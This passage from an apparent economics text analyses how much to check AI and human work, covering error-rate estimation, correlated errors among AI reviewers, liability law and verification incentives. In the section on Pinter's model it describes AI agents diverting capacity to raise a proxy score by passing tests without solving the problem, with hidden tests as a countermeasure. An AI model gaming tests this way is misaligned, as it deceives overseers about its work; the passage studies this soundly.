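Supervisors have to estimate the error rate, the mean search time and the cost of an escaped error, which the analysis so far has treated as known. They rely mostly on records of earlier checks, which contain only the errors that someone looked for and found. Those are rarely a fair sample of the errors in the work.

### Error rates from selective checks

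Suppose the invoice office reviews only the riskier part of its batch of 1,000, the 250 changed orders and the 50 invoices from new suppliers. If the clerk misses nothing, these 300 invoices yield 26.5 errors on average, a rate of 8.8%, compared with 3% for the whole batch. The 700 repeat orders contain 3.5 errors on average, but the records show none because nobody reviewed those orders. If the office relied on these records, it would greatly overestimate its overall error rate and conclude that its repeat orders had no errors.

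It can correct both mistakes by also reviewing a random tenth of the repeat orders and counting each error there as ten. The 70 sampled invoices contain 0.35 errors on average, which count as 3.5, so the estimated total is 30 errors, or a rate of 3%. The estimate is right on average but noisy, since the sample contains no errors about 70% of the time.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used this kind of weighting. Experts reviewed 100 claims about heart disease that an automated checker had accepted, including extra claims chosen because a second AI judge disputed them. The experts found errors in 27.3% of the disputed claims and 2.2% of the randomly chosen ones. The raw error rate was 5%, but the weighted estimate for all accepted claims was 3.2%. Because the experts found only five errors, the confidence interval was wide, from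 0.7% to 6.7%.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) separates two kinds of audit for the same reason. It chooses most audits to collect unpaid tax, but it also examines about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year and uses only those to estimate how much tax people underreport. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used records of these random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which returns to audit. Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised a lot of revenue but gave a badly biased estimate of overall underreporting. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias.

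Random selection doesn't help with kinds of error the checker never looks for. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI systems that write up doctors' appointments, deliberately left out stigmatising language and mistakes in drug terminology. It warns that these errors are "not measured and are not zero".

### Measuring the catch rate

A list of caught errors doesn't show how many the clerk missed, but the office can estimate the catch rate by planting errors. If it adds 50 false invoices to the pile and the clerk finds 35, the estimated catch rate is 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points.

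The estimate applies to real errors only if they are as easy to find as the planted ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two AI models on manuscripts with 145 verified errors. From the text alone, the better model found 67% of the invalid statistical claims but only 36% of the contradictory numbers, and neither model found any case where the text reversed a trend. An office that planted mostly invalid statistical claims would think its reviewer much better than it is.

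The other remedy is to have two people review the same work independently. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If that rate holds for all the errors, the second reviewer's 15 are half of the total, so about 30 exist. The two found 25 between them, so both missed about 5. In general, the estimated total is

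first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors ÷ shared errors.

Biologists use this formula to estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated its use in software inspections. They recommended Chapman's version, which corrects a bias in small samples by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result. Here it gives 29.5.

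They also point out that a poor estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose an inspection finds 20 of 30 errors, and the firm wants to repeat any inspection that finds less than 57%. If the formula gives a total of 24, the inspection appears to have found 83% of the errors instead of 67%, but both figures are above 57%, so the firm is still right to accept it.

### When reviewers share blind spots

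The overlap formula underestimates the number of errors if the reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a document contains 20 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 20 errors, and 16.4 of them are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 20 × 20 ÷ 16.4 = 24.4. The reviewers have found 23.6 between them, so only about one error seems to remain, but more than 16 do. If the reviewers instead divide the work, with one reading the figures and the other the text, their lists hardly overlap and the estimated total is far too high.

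In tests on real inspections, capture-recapture estimates have mostly been too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several versions of the method on requirements documents with a known number of defects. Here too the estimates tended to be low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The researchers recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

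AI reviewers may share more blind spots than people do. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by an AI model. Two reviews by the same model, each in a new session, together found 64 of the errors (42.7%). When two sessions of the same model reviewed the work, about 52% of the errors found by either were found by both. At that overlap, the formula would give a total of about 71 errors, less than half the true number.

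Replacing one of the two reviews with one by a leading model from another developer raised the share found to 56.7%. This wasn't significantly better than using the other developer's model for both reviews, so the gain may come from that model being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests. If k reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

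k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be matters of interpretation.

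Other tests also found correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families and prompts did not remove the shared errors. Better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models. A supervisor who multiplies the miss rates of several AI reviewers will greatly underestimate how many errors get past all of them.

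### Search times and escape costs

An analyst who estimates the mean search time, κ, from records of past checks will also underestimate it, because the records omit errors that would have taken longer to find than the check lasted. If κ is 5 minutes and every check lasts 12.3 minutes, the errors found take only 3.9 minutes on average. Under the exponential detection law, an analyst who set κ to 3.9 would check for about 10.5 minutes, and the expected cost per report would rise by less than half a minute. The mistake does much more harm if some kinds of error are so hard to find that they hardly appear in the records.

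Escape costs are harder to estimate because they arrive late. Suppose the delay between issuing a report and incurring the loss from a wrong figure in it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one year. If an office issues reports at a steady rate, only 37% of the losses from a year's reports will have appeared by the end of that year. An office that replaces its AI system every year must therefore decide how closely to check the current system's work before it has seen the full cost of that system's errors.

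Heavy-tailed losses make the problem worse, since an office's records may not include a large one. Lijo calculates how large the escape cost must be to change the decision, rather than trying to measure it. If an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if the loss per error is less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes. A supervisor may be able to tell whether the loss exceeds ten hours without knowing the exact figure.

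### How many clean audits justify not checking

An analyst should stop checking when the error rate falls below the break-even rate q†, which is 0.85% in the running example. The analyst can test this by thoroughly auditing n reports. If all of them are correct, the error rate is probably low, but it may not be zero.

With an error rate of q, the chance that n independent reports are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

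q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who claimed their operations had no complications. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

The analyst needs 352 clean audits to bring the upper bound down to 0.85%, which takes 88 hours at 15 minutes each. Under the exponential law, a 15-minute audit catches 95% of errors, so allowing for missed errors raises the number of audits to about 370. The audits must also cover the same kind of task, and a new version of the AI system may require a new set. If an escaped error costs ten times as much, q† falls to a tenth of its value and the analyst needs ten times as many audits.

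Many workers who are accurate enough to go unchecked will fail this test. A worker with an error rate of 0.5% has only a 17% chance of producing 352 correct reports in a row, and even one with a rate of 0.1% has only a 70% chance. If the audits find one error, the analyst needs about 560 audits in total to reach the same confidence.

With lower stakes, the test is much easier to pass. The AI model that drafted the briefs for Lijo's experiment made no errors of its own in 140 of them, so its error rate was probably below 2.1%. The break-even rate there was 4.5%, and about 67 clean audits would have been enough to show that the error rate was probably below it. Lijo concluded that the review could have been skipped. The evidence is weaker than 140 independent briefs would provide, because the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings.

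Requiring 95% confidence is also stricter than the break-even test, which depends on the expected error rate, not the highest plausible one. If every rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely before any audits, the expected rate after n clean audits is 1/(n + 2). This falls to 0.85% after 116 audits, a third of the number needed for 95% confidence. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that the 3/n rule is pessimistic, and that combining several such bounds makes it more so. A supervisor who added up the upper bounds for ten kinds of error would greatly overstate the total risk.

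### Random audits below the break-even rate

An analyst who stops checking an AI system's work still needs a way to notice changes, such as an update that raises the system's error rate. The same is true of a factory that is right to inspect nothing. Random audits can reveal such changes, so they can be worthwhile even when each one costs more than it saves by catching errors.

Suppose the error rate is 0.5%, but once in every 10,000 reports on average it jumps to 10%. A 15-minute audit at the lower rate avoids 2.8 minutes of expected loss, so it costs 12.2 minutes net. After a jump, each unchecked report loses 41.7 minutes more than it would with the best check. If the analyst audits a share a of reports, the first audit to find an error comes after about 1/(0.095a) reports at the higher rate, because 10% of reports are wrong and the audit catches 95% of those. The cost per report is then

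12.2a + (1/10,000) × 41.7/(0.095a),

which is lowest when a is about 6%. This is the square-root rule for hidden faults again, with audits in place of inspections. At that rate the audits and the delay in noticing a jump cost about 1.5 minutes per report in total. The calculation ignores false alarms. An audit will occasionally find an error when the rate is still 0.5%, so the analyst should respond by auditing more reports for a while before returning to full checks.

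The error rate found in the audits applies to the unchecked reports only if the audits are random. Random audits also improve targeted checking, because the IRS uses them to build the score by which it chooses other returns to audit. Some critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and Henderson and colleagues looked for a method that would need fewer of them. Their method selects returns at random but gives riskier ones a higher probability, then weights the results to correct for this. It collected about as much revenue as the other methods and gave an unbiased estimate of underreporting, though the estimate varied more from one simulation to the next.

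### Stopping while still learning

Software testers face the problem within a single project, because they can only find out how many faults a program contains by continuing to test it. In 1988, Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows worked out a rule for when to stop. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a statistical note that shares their paper's title, explains the rule.

Let f be the cost of another day of testing, including the cost of delaying the release. Fixing a fault after release costs c − R more than fixing it before, and each fault takes κ days to find on average, independently of the others. If testers have found k faults after t days, they have probably found a share 1 − exp(−t/κ) of the total. The estimated number left is therefore

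k ÷ (exp(t/κ) − 1).

The next day of testing should find about 1/κ of these, and each saves c − R. The testers should stop once

(c − R)/κ × k ÷ (exp(t/κ) − 1) ≤ f.

At that point they expect fκ/(c − R) faults to remain. As with the analyst's reports, this number doesn't depend on how many faults the program had at the start. The testers don't need to know this total in advance, because the number found so far gives an increasingly good estimate of it. The rule is accurate when the number of faults is large.

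The note applies the rule to a simulated program with 1,250 faults that take 50 days each to find on average. If a late repair costs more than an early one by a fifth of the cost of a day of testing, testing should stop after 82 days. By then testers have found 989 faults, and the rest are estimated at 260.9, compared with a true count of 261. If the extra cost of a late repair equaled that of a full day of testing, testing should last about 161 days and would leave about 50 faults.

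The close match shows little about real software, since the simulated faults follow the rule's assumptions. Fixing a fault often creates new ones, as the note points out. New finds can also decline because the remaining faults are harder to find, in which case more remain than the formula suggests. The 1988 rule also assumed that testers know how quickly faults turn up. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (Dalal and Mallows, 1990) presents two variants of the rule that drop this assumption.

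### The cost of misjudging the error rate

*Over-trust* means believing the error rate to be lower than it is. Suppose the true rate is q but the analyst believes it is q/m, so m = 10 means tenfold over-trust. Under the exponential law, the analyst checks for

κ·ln(q/(m·q†)) = v* − κ·ln m

minutes, which saves κ·ln m minutes of checking. The share of reports with an escaped error rises from q† to m·q†. Each of the extra escapes loses c − R, and since q† = κ/(c − R), the additional loss is

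(m − 1)·q†·(c − R) = κ·(m − 1).

Subtracting the time saved gives the net cost of the misjudgement,

κ·(m − 1 − ln m).

The formula also applies to distrust, where m is below one. The loss is 6.7κ for tenfold over-trust and 1.4κ for tenfold distrust. The table gives the results in minutes for a true error rate of 10%, with κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600.

| Error rate the analyst believes | Checking time | Reports with an escaped error | Total expected cost | Cost of the misjudgement |
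|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 8.5% | 51.8 | 33.5 |
| 3.3% | 6.8 | 2.5% | 22.8 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 1.7% | 19.9 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 18.3 | 0 |
| 20% | 15.8 | 0.42% | 19.3 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.28% | 20.5 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 23.9 | 0.085% | 25.4 | 7.0 |

Being wrong by a factor of two in either direction does little harm. The direction matters more for larger mistakes, because the time wasted through distrust grows with the logarithm of the factor, while the number of errors missed through over-trust grows in proportion to it. In the rule for spacing inspections, by contrast, intervals that are too long or too short by the same factor are equally harmful.

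Over-trust can look like a gain to anyone who measures only working time. In the first row of the table, the analyst spends about 12 minutes less on each report, counting both checking and repairs. Including the harm from escaped errors turns that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

Lijo, who derived the formula, concludes that a supervisor who has to be wrong should err on the side of distrust. A careful estimate still needs no added safety margin. If the error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the best level of checking is the one for the average rate, 10%, and using the average already allows for the greater harm of trusting too much. It would be a mistake to use a figure such as 4%, which is roughly midway between the two rates in ratio terms.

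Underestimating the avoidable loss by a factor of m loses as much time as underestimating the error rate by the same factor, because the best checking time depends only on the product of the two. An analyst who counted only the 37% of losses that appear in the first year would check each report for five minutes too little, for a net loss of 3.6 minutes per report.

The formula requires the exponential law, at most one error per report, successful repairs and a checking time fixed in advance. It also applies only if the analyst should check and still does despite the mistaken belief, so q must be above both q† and m·q†. If over-trust leads the analyst to stop checking, the loss can grow no larger than the loss from not checking. At an error rate of 3%, for example, tenfold over-trust loses 6.4 minutes instead of 33.5. When q is below q†, over-trust does no harm because the analyst shouldn't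 check anyway.

A weaker result holds for any detection curve. An analyst who believes the error rate is lower checks for the same time or less and lets through at least as many errors.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo's experiment with financial briefs also tested the effect of over-trust on AI reviewers. Each one-page brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The figures came from company filings made after the models' training data ended, so the reviewers couldn't rely on memory. Each brief contained either no error or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or company, or one with two digits swapped.

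The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time. The stated penalty was 3 minutes per lookup and 600 per escaped error. A separate program counted the lookups and scored the final briefs.

Lijo first fixed the number of lookups to measure the catch rate, using 25 drafts with errors for each number.

| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
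|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Returns diminished, as the exponential law predicts. With a single lookup, the reviewer picked the line containing the error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice.

In the next part, the reviewer knew the true error rate and chose how much to check. Of the 120 reviews, 96% were the all-or-nothing kind described earlier. In many reviews at the lowest error rate, the reviewer explicitly compared the time needed for a full check with the expected loss, but did not consider a partial check, which would have been slightly better. At an error rate of 5%, the total expected loss with a single lookup is 3 + 0.05 × 0.68 × 600 = 23.4 minutes, compared with 27 for a full check and 30 for no check.

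To create over-trust, Lijo took 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% and had the reviewer check each one under different instructions.

| What the reviewer was told | Reviews with no lookups | Briefs sent out with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| The true rate, 30% | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| A false rate, 3% | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |
| A false rate, 3%, with a warning to treat such claims as unverified | At least 26 of 40 | 17.5% |

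When the reviewer was told, falsely, that the error rate was 3% and was given no warning, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to wrong figures, a net loss of 114 minutes by the times given in its instructions. A 3% rate was below break-even, so not checking would have been right if the rate had been true. The warning made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews that included it, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

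Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the planted error, it corrected the brief. All 16 wrong briefs came from reviews that never looked up such a line, so the reviewer had not become more willing to accept bad figures that it saw. This suggests that a supervisor should control how much an AI reviewer checks, or withhold claims about the worker's reliability, instead of telling the reviewer to be sceptical.

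The experiment tested one reviewer model on one kind of task, with no human participants. The prompt gave the costs, so the reviewer mostly showed that it could follow the arithmetic it was given, whereas a person would have to judge the cost of an error without being told. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones, and Lijo could not compare the two because the drafting model made no errors of its own.

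The experiment also could not test the prediction of a constant escape rate, because no errors escaped at the higher error rates and almost no drafts contained an error at the lower ones. Lijo set the hypotheses and the analysis before the main run but did not register them with an outside body.

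## When the supervisor does not bear the full loss

The analyst in the running example weighs each minute of checking against a loss of 600 minutes if an error goes uncaught. But much of that loss may fall on the client who relied on the report, or on people who never saw it. An office that counts only its own share of the loss will check too little.

### Private and social optima

The *social optimum* is the amount of checking that minimises the total cost to everyone, and the *private optimum* is the amount that minimises the cost to the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor bears a share b of the escape cost and pays for all the checking and repairs. The private first-order condition is

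q·s′(v)·(bc − R) = 1.

Under the exponential detection law, the break-even error rate rises from κ/(c − R) to κ/(bc − R).

Suppose κ = 5, R = 10, c = 600 and the error rate is 10%, but the office bears only 60 of the 600 minutes. Catching an error then saves the office 50 minutes instead of 590, so its break-even error rate rises from 0.85% to 5/50 = 10%. This equals the actual error rate, so the office stops checking. It loses an average of 6 minutes per report by signing reports unread. Reading each one for the socially optimal 12.3 minutes would raise its average loss to 13.8 minutes, including the reading time, but would reduce everyone else's from 54 minutes per report to 4.6.

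| Share of the escape cost that the office bears | Checking time (minutes) | Reports with an escaped error | Cost to the office | Cost to others | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 18.3 | 0 | 18.3 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 1.7% | 14.8 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| 25% | 5.1 | 3.6% | 11.1 | 16.1 | 27.2 |
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 6.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 |

Bearing only part of the loss has the same effect as over-trust. The office behaves as if the avoidable loss were smaller by a factor of m = (c − R)/(bc − R), and as long as it still checks, the extra cost to society is again κ·(m − 1 − ln m). When the office bears half the loss, the total cost of each report rises by only 1.6 minutes, so the law can get most of the benefit without shifting the whole loss onto the office.

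The office pays the whole repair cost, so if it bears less than 10/600, or 1.7%, of the escape cost, it gains nothing even by correcting an error it has already found.

### Negligence law as a break-even test

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand stated a test for negligence that closely resembles the break-even test. The case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak, and the barge sank. Hand reasoned that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability P of an accident, the size L of the loss and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner was negligent if

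B < P × L.

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, which is a form of monitoring. Because no one was aboard, the owner could not recover the full loss from the other companies.

The formula can require too much care when it is applied to total costs. Reading a report for 20 minutes avoids 57.9 minutes of expected loss, so an analyst who reads for only 12.3 minutes seems negligent. John Prather Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973) put the test in marginal form, comparing the cost of a little more care with the expected loss it would avoid. Going from 12.3 minutes to 20 takes 7.7 minutes and avoids only 3.9 minutes of loss, so stopping at 12.3 isn't negligent. Stopping after five minutes is negligent, because the next 7.3 minutes would avoid 16.7 minutes of loss.

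Suppose courts apply the marginal test, and an office that reads a report for less than 12.3 minutes must bear the whole loss when an error escapes. The office then loses the equivalent of 13.8 minutes per report if it meets the standard and at least 18.3 if it falls short, so it chooses to meet it.

*Strict liability*, under which the office pays for every escaped error however careful it was, also leads to 12.3 minutes of checking. But the office then bears the full cost of 18.3 minutes, which affects how many reports it issues. If a report is worth 16 minutes, an office under a negligence rule will profit from issuing it even though its total cost is greater than its value, while an office under strict liability won't issue it.

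Negligence has an advantage when the client can also check, as in Brown's model, where both the injurer and the victim choose how much care to take. A client who is always fully compensated has no reason to check a figure before acting on it, but negligence provides one by leaving the client with the losses that occur even when the office has been careful.

#### Injurers who cannot pay and harm that nobody can trace

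Liability works only if the office can pay. If it would go out of business after losing the equivalent of 60 minutes, strict liability for 600 minutes has the same effect as a 10% share, and the office doesn't check. If it can lose up to 300 minutes, it reads for 8.8 minutes. A negligence rule works better in this second case. The office loses the equivalent of 13.8 minutes per report if it meets the standard and at least 14.8 if it falls short, so it still reads for 12.3. But the court has to know the right standard and find out how long the analyst read.

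Victims must also be able to trace their losses. Suppose the whole loss falls on clients and only one in ten can show that a wrong report caused it. The office's expected liability is then 60 minutes per escaped error, and it again stops checking. A court could multiply the damages by ten, much as Becker proposed offsetting rare detection with heavy fines, but the office is less likely to be able to pay the resulting award of 6,000 minutes. Delay makes losses harder both to trace and to recover, because an office may have closed by the time a loss appears.

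### An employee who checks on an institution's behalf

Losses can also be split within an organisation. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, an employee decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking the result. The institution cares about the result but doesn't control either decision.

In the paper's main illustration, a correct result is worth 14 units more than a wrong one to the employee and 26 units more to the institution. The employee gets 75% of tasks right by hand, and the AI system gets 65% right at no cost. The institution counts only 30% of the employee's cost of effort.

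An employee who can't spot the AI system's errors can either do the task by hand, which takes one unit of effort, or pass on the AI system's work unread. Manual work is worth 14 × 0.75 − 1 = 9.5 to the employee and passing on the AI system's work is worth 14 × 0.65 = 9.1, so the employee works by hand. If the AI system's accuracy improves from 65% to 70%, passing on its work is worth 9.8, and the employee switches. The value to the institution then falls from 26 × 0.75 − 0.3 = 19.2 to 26 × 0.70 = 18.2. With these numbers, an AI system that is right between about 68% and 74% of the time leaves the institution worse off than having no AI system.

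The loss occurs because a correct result is worth less to the employee than to the institution. If it were worth 26 units to both, the employee would keep working by hand when the AI system was right 70% of the time. In this model, access to AI can't make the institution worse off when the two have the same payoffs.

Small differences in the ability to verify can also produce large differences in behaviour. Suppose the AI system is again right 65% of the time, and employees differ only in how easily they spot its errors. Employees below a certain ability do every task by hand. An employee just above that level delegates every task, spends about three-quarters of the maximum effort on checking and catches 35% of the AI system's errors. At this point the value to the institution falls from 19.2 to 19.0, and recovers only at higher levels of ability. The switch is sudden because the employee's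 payoff changes in proportion to the share of tasks delegated, so either none or all is best. Adding a cost that rises faster than the amount of delegation makes the change more gradual.

The paper applies its model to one clinician's readings of 38 X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician agreed with experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases. With an AI system that was right in 36.8% of cases, the clinician agreed with them in 39.5%. This fits the idea that a weaker AI system can lower the quality of a person's work, but the researchers left out cases in which the clinician had overruled a correct AI answer. The measured reading times were also longer with the AI system, though not after the researchers subtracted an estimate of the time spent using the interface. They present the exercise as an example of how to fit the model to data, not as a test of the model.

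### Firms that pass the harm on

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply a similar argument to the whole economy. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. AI agents can therefore do a growing amount of work that people can't afford to check. Releasing some of that work unverified becomes the profitable choice, because the firm keeps the gains while others share the risk.

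In an eight-hour day, an analyst can read 39 reports for 12.3 minutes each. If an AI system writes 400 reports a day, the analyst can properly check about a tenth of them. Suppose each report is worth 20 minutes to the office, which bears 60 of the 600 minutes lost when an error escapes. On average, the office gains 14 minutes by releasing an unread report, while others lose 54. The office therefore benefits from issuing the reports it has no time to check, even though society would be better off if it didn't.

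Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable reviewers to shrink. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, which AI systems are taking over, and senior staff who record their knowledge help train their replacements. Using AI to check AI may create false confidence.

The argument depends on verification remaining expensive compared with automation. Catalini and colleagues support this by observing that the first widely used AI products were in areas where people can check the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. That pattern fits their theory, but early systems may also have been best at these tasks.

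Better displays of an agent's work have made some human checking faster and more accurate, but AI judges make some of the same errors as one another, which limits how far they can replace human checkers. Neither finding shows whether the cost of verification will fall as fast as the cost of automation.

Catalini and colleagues don't consider the outcome inevitable, and much depends on training. According to *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the work from Catalini's own school, MIT Sloan, practising with AI could compress years of experience into months. That would offset some of the loss of junior jobs, but the press release gives no supporting data.

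### Owners who may check too much

Firms don't always check too little, even when their AI agents put others at risk. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms combine human labour with the work of AI agents. Each agent values both its firm's profit and a *proxy score*, which it might raise by passing a test without solving the problem being tested. To raise this score, the agent diverts some computing capacity from useful work. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a *common loss* that destroys part of everyone's income becomes more likely. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which weakens an agent's incentive to pursue the score.

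Suppose first that a common loss is impossible. An owner who verifies more gets more useful work from their AI agent and wants to hire more people to work alongside it. Each owner estimates the gain at the current wage, but if every firm verifies more, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, so agents divert more capacity than the owners expected. The owners have therefore overestimated the return to verification, and a small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off.

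The possibility of a common loss has the opposite effect, because verification by one firm reduces the risk for all firms and the owner ignores that benefit. Owners spend too little on verification if this effect is larger than the effect on wages. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert about 37% of capacity and there is about a 4% chance of a loss that halves everyone's income. Applying Pinter's formulas to these numbers gives a benefit from lower risk about four times as large as the wage effect, so these owners verify too little.

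A firmer result is that people are better off if all firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification, even when extra verification alone would make them worse off. With the common risk held constant, better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays the same while agents divert less. Less diversion then reduces the common risk.

This result requires that agents divert some capacity, that the diversion raises the common risk, and that owners have already chosen both kinds of spending to maximise their own returns. In the model, a higher risk of loss also makes useful work less rewarding, which leads agents to divert more and raises the risk further. This feedback must be weak enough to die out.

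The result doesn't show that a government should subsidise verification, since a subsidy would change other choices too. The effect of taxing AI capacity is also uncertain. In an example with two industries, a small tax on AI capacity in the first makes people better off, but a small tax in the second makes them worse off. This is because more AI capacity in the second industry makes the first industry's product scarcer and more valuable, which draws the first industry's agents back to useful work.

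The wage effect matters only when many firms change their verification together, so it gives a single office no reason to check less. The effect may also depend on timing. Pinter finds a similar wage effect on investment in AI capacity, but that effect disappears if firms hire before their agents decide how to use the capacity.

Pinter had no data on how much capacity agents divert, so he or she asked four language models for plausible values, three times each. Their central answers implied that agents divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity and that the chance of a common loss in a year is between 0.1% and 1.3%. These estimates are for an imaginary group of software firms, and the questions did not cover the cost of verification, so the answers don't settle whether real owners verify too little.

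### Comparing the remedies

The following table shows several remedies applied to an office whose reports have an error rate of 10%. It leaves out the costs of courts, insurers and regulators, and the cost of developing new tools.

| Arrangement | Checking time (minutes) | Reports with an escaped error | Total expected cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office bears 60 of 600 minutes | 0 | 10% | 60.0 |
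| Strict liability for the full loss | 12.3 | 0.85% | 18.3 |
| Strict liability, but the office can lose at most 300 minutes | 8.8 | 1.7% | 20.0 |
| Strict liability with full insurance at a fixed premium | 0 | 10% | 60.0 |
| Mandatory checks of the right length | 12.3 | 0.85% | 18.3 |
| Shared tool that halves κ, office bears 60 minutes | 1.7 | 5% | 32.2 |
| Shared tool that halves κ, office bears 300 minutes | 6.1 | 0.86% | 12.2 |

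Liability requires the least information from the authorities when harm is traceable and the office can pay for it. Under strict liability, a court needs to know only who made the error and what it cost. The office decides how much to check, since it knows its own work best.

*Insurance* can ensure that victims are compensated, but it may remove the office's reason to check. A fully insured office with a fixed premium bears none of the loss and signs every report without reading it, so the insurer has to charge a premium worth 60 minutes per report. If the insurer can confirm that the office reads each report for 12.3 minutes, it can charge 5.1 minutes instead. The office then saves about 55 minutes in premiums by spending 13 on checking and repairs. The insurer could also make the office bear the first 300 minutes of each loss, which would lead the office to read each report for 8.8 minutes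 without any inspection by the insurer.

An office with few assets won't buy such insurance. If it can lose at most 60 minutes, it loses 6 minutes per report by staying uninsured, compared with 18.3 if it buys insurance and checks properly. The law would therefore have to make insurance compulsory. Insurers also rely on most clients not making claims at the same time, and a fault in a widely used AI system could affect all their clients at once. Catalini and colleagues expect some firms to sell AI output with a promise to cover its failures. This would give the seller a reason to check, provided it could afford to keep the promise.

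*Mandated audits* don't depend on tracing harm or on the office's wealth, but the regulator has to know how much checking to require. A rule requiring 12.3 minutes suits an error rate of 10%. It would more than double the total cost for an office with an error rate of 1%, and would fall 5.5 minutes short for one with a rate of 30%. An office that doesn't want to check can also keep a report open for 12 minutes without reading it carefully. Auditors can avoid this by rechecking a random sample of finished reports and penalising the errors they find. They must be independent, because an auditor chosen and paid by the office has a reason to find few errors.

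An institution can also pay its own staff to check. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a reward equal to a fifth of the cost of verification leads more employees to verify the AI system's work and shrinks the range of employees for whom AI lowers quality. The benefit varies with ability. Because the institution pays for effort, it also pays for checks that find no errors.

*Shared verification tools*, such as public collections of verified facts or software that traces each figure to its source, make checking faster for everyone. A single firm has too little reason to develop them because most of the benefit goes to others, so Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat them as public goods. In the table, a tool that halves the mean search time gets the office to check again, even though it still bears only 60 minutes of the loss. But the office reads for only 1.7 minutes, when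 7.9 would now be best for society. If it also bears half the loss, the total cost falls from 32.2 minutes to 12.2, so faster checking works much better when combined with liability.

Sharing a program also means that every office will miss the errors the program can't detect. Random checks done without the program would help reveal these errors, but each office would again pay for its own checks while others received most of the benefit.

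## Field estimates of the return to more monitoring

The analyst's error rate, search time and losses were invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Several groups of economists and lawyers have tried to measure the equivalent quantities in real agencies to see whether slightly more checking would avoid more loss than it costs.

### Patent examination

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention, and the US Patent Office is supposed to refuse applications for inventions that are obvious or not new. An invalid patent that the office grants is an escaped error. A court can still strike it down, so lawsuits provide a second, far more thorough check on the few patents that are litigated.

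Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, argued that the office is right to leave most of the checking to the courts. At the time, examiners spent an average of 18 hours on each application. They clearly let bad patents through, since courts found 46% of patents invalid in cases that reached a final judgment on validity. But owners sued over at most 2% of patents, and Lemley guessed that about 5% led to a lawsuit or a paid licence. Owners let nearly two-thirds lapse early by not paying renewal fees. In his view, an invalid patent that nobody enforces does little harm, so its escape cost is close to zero.

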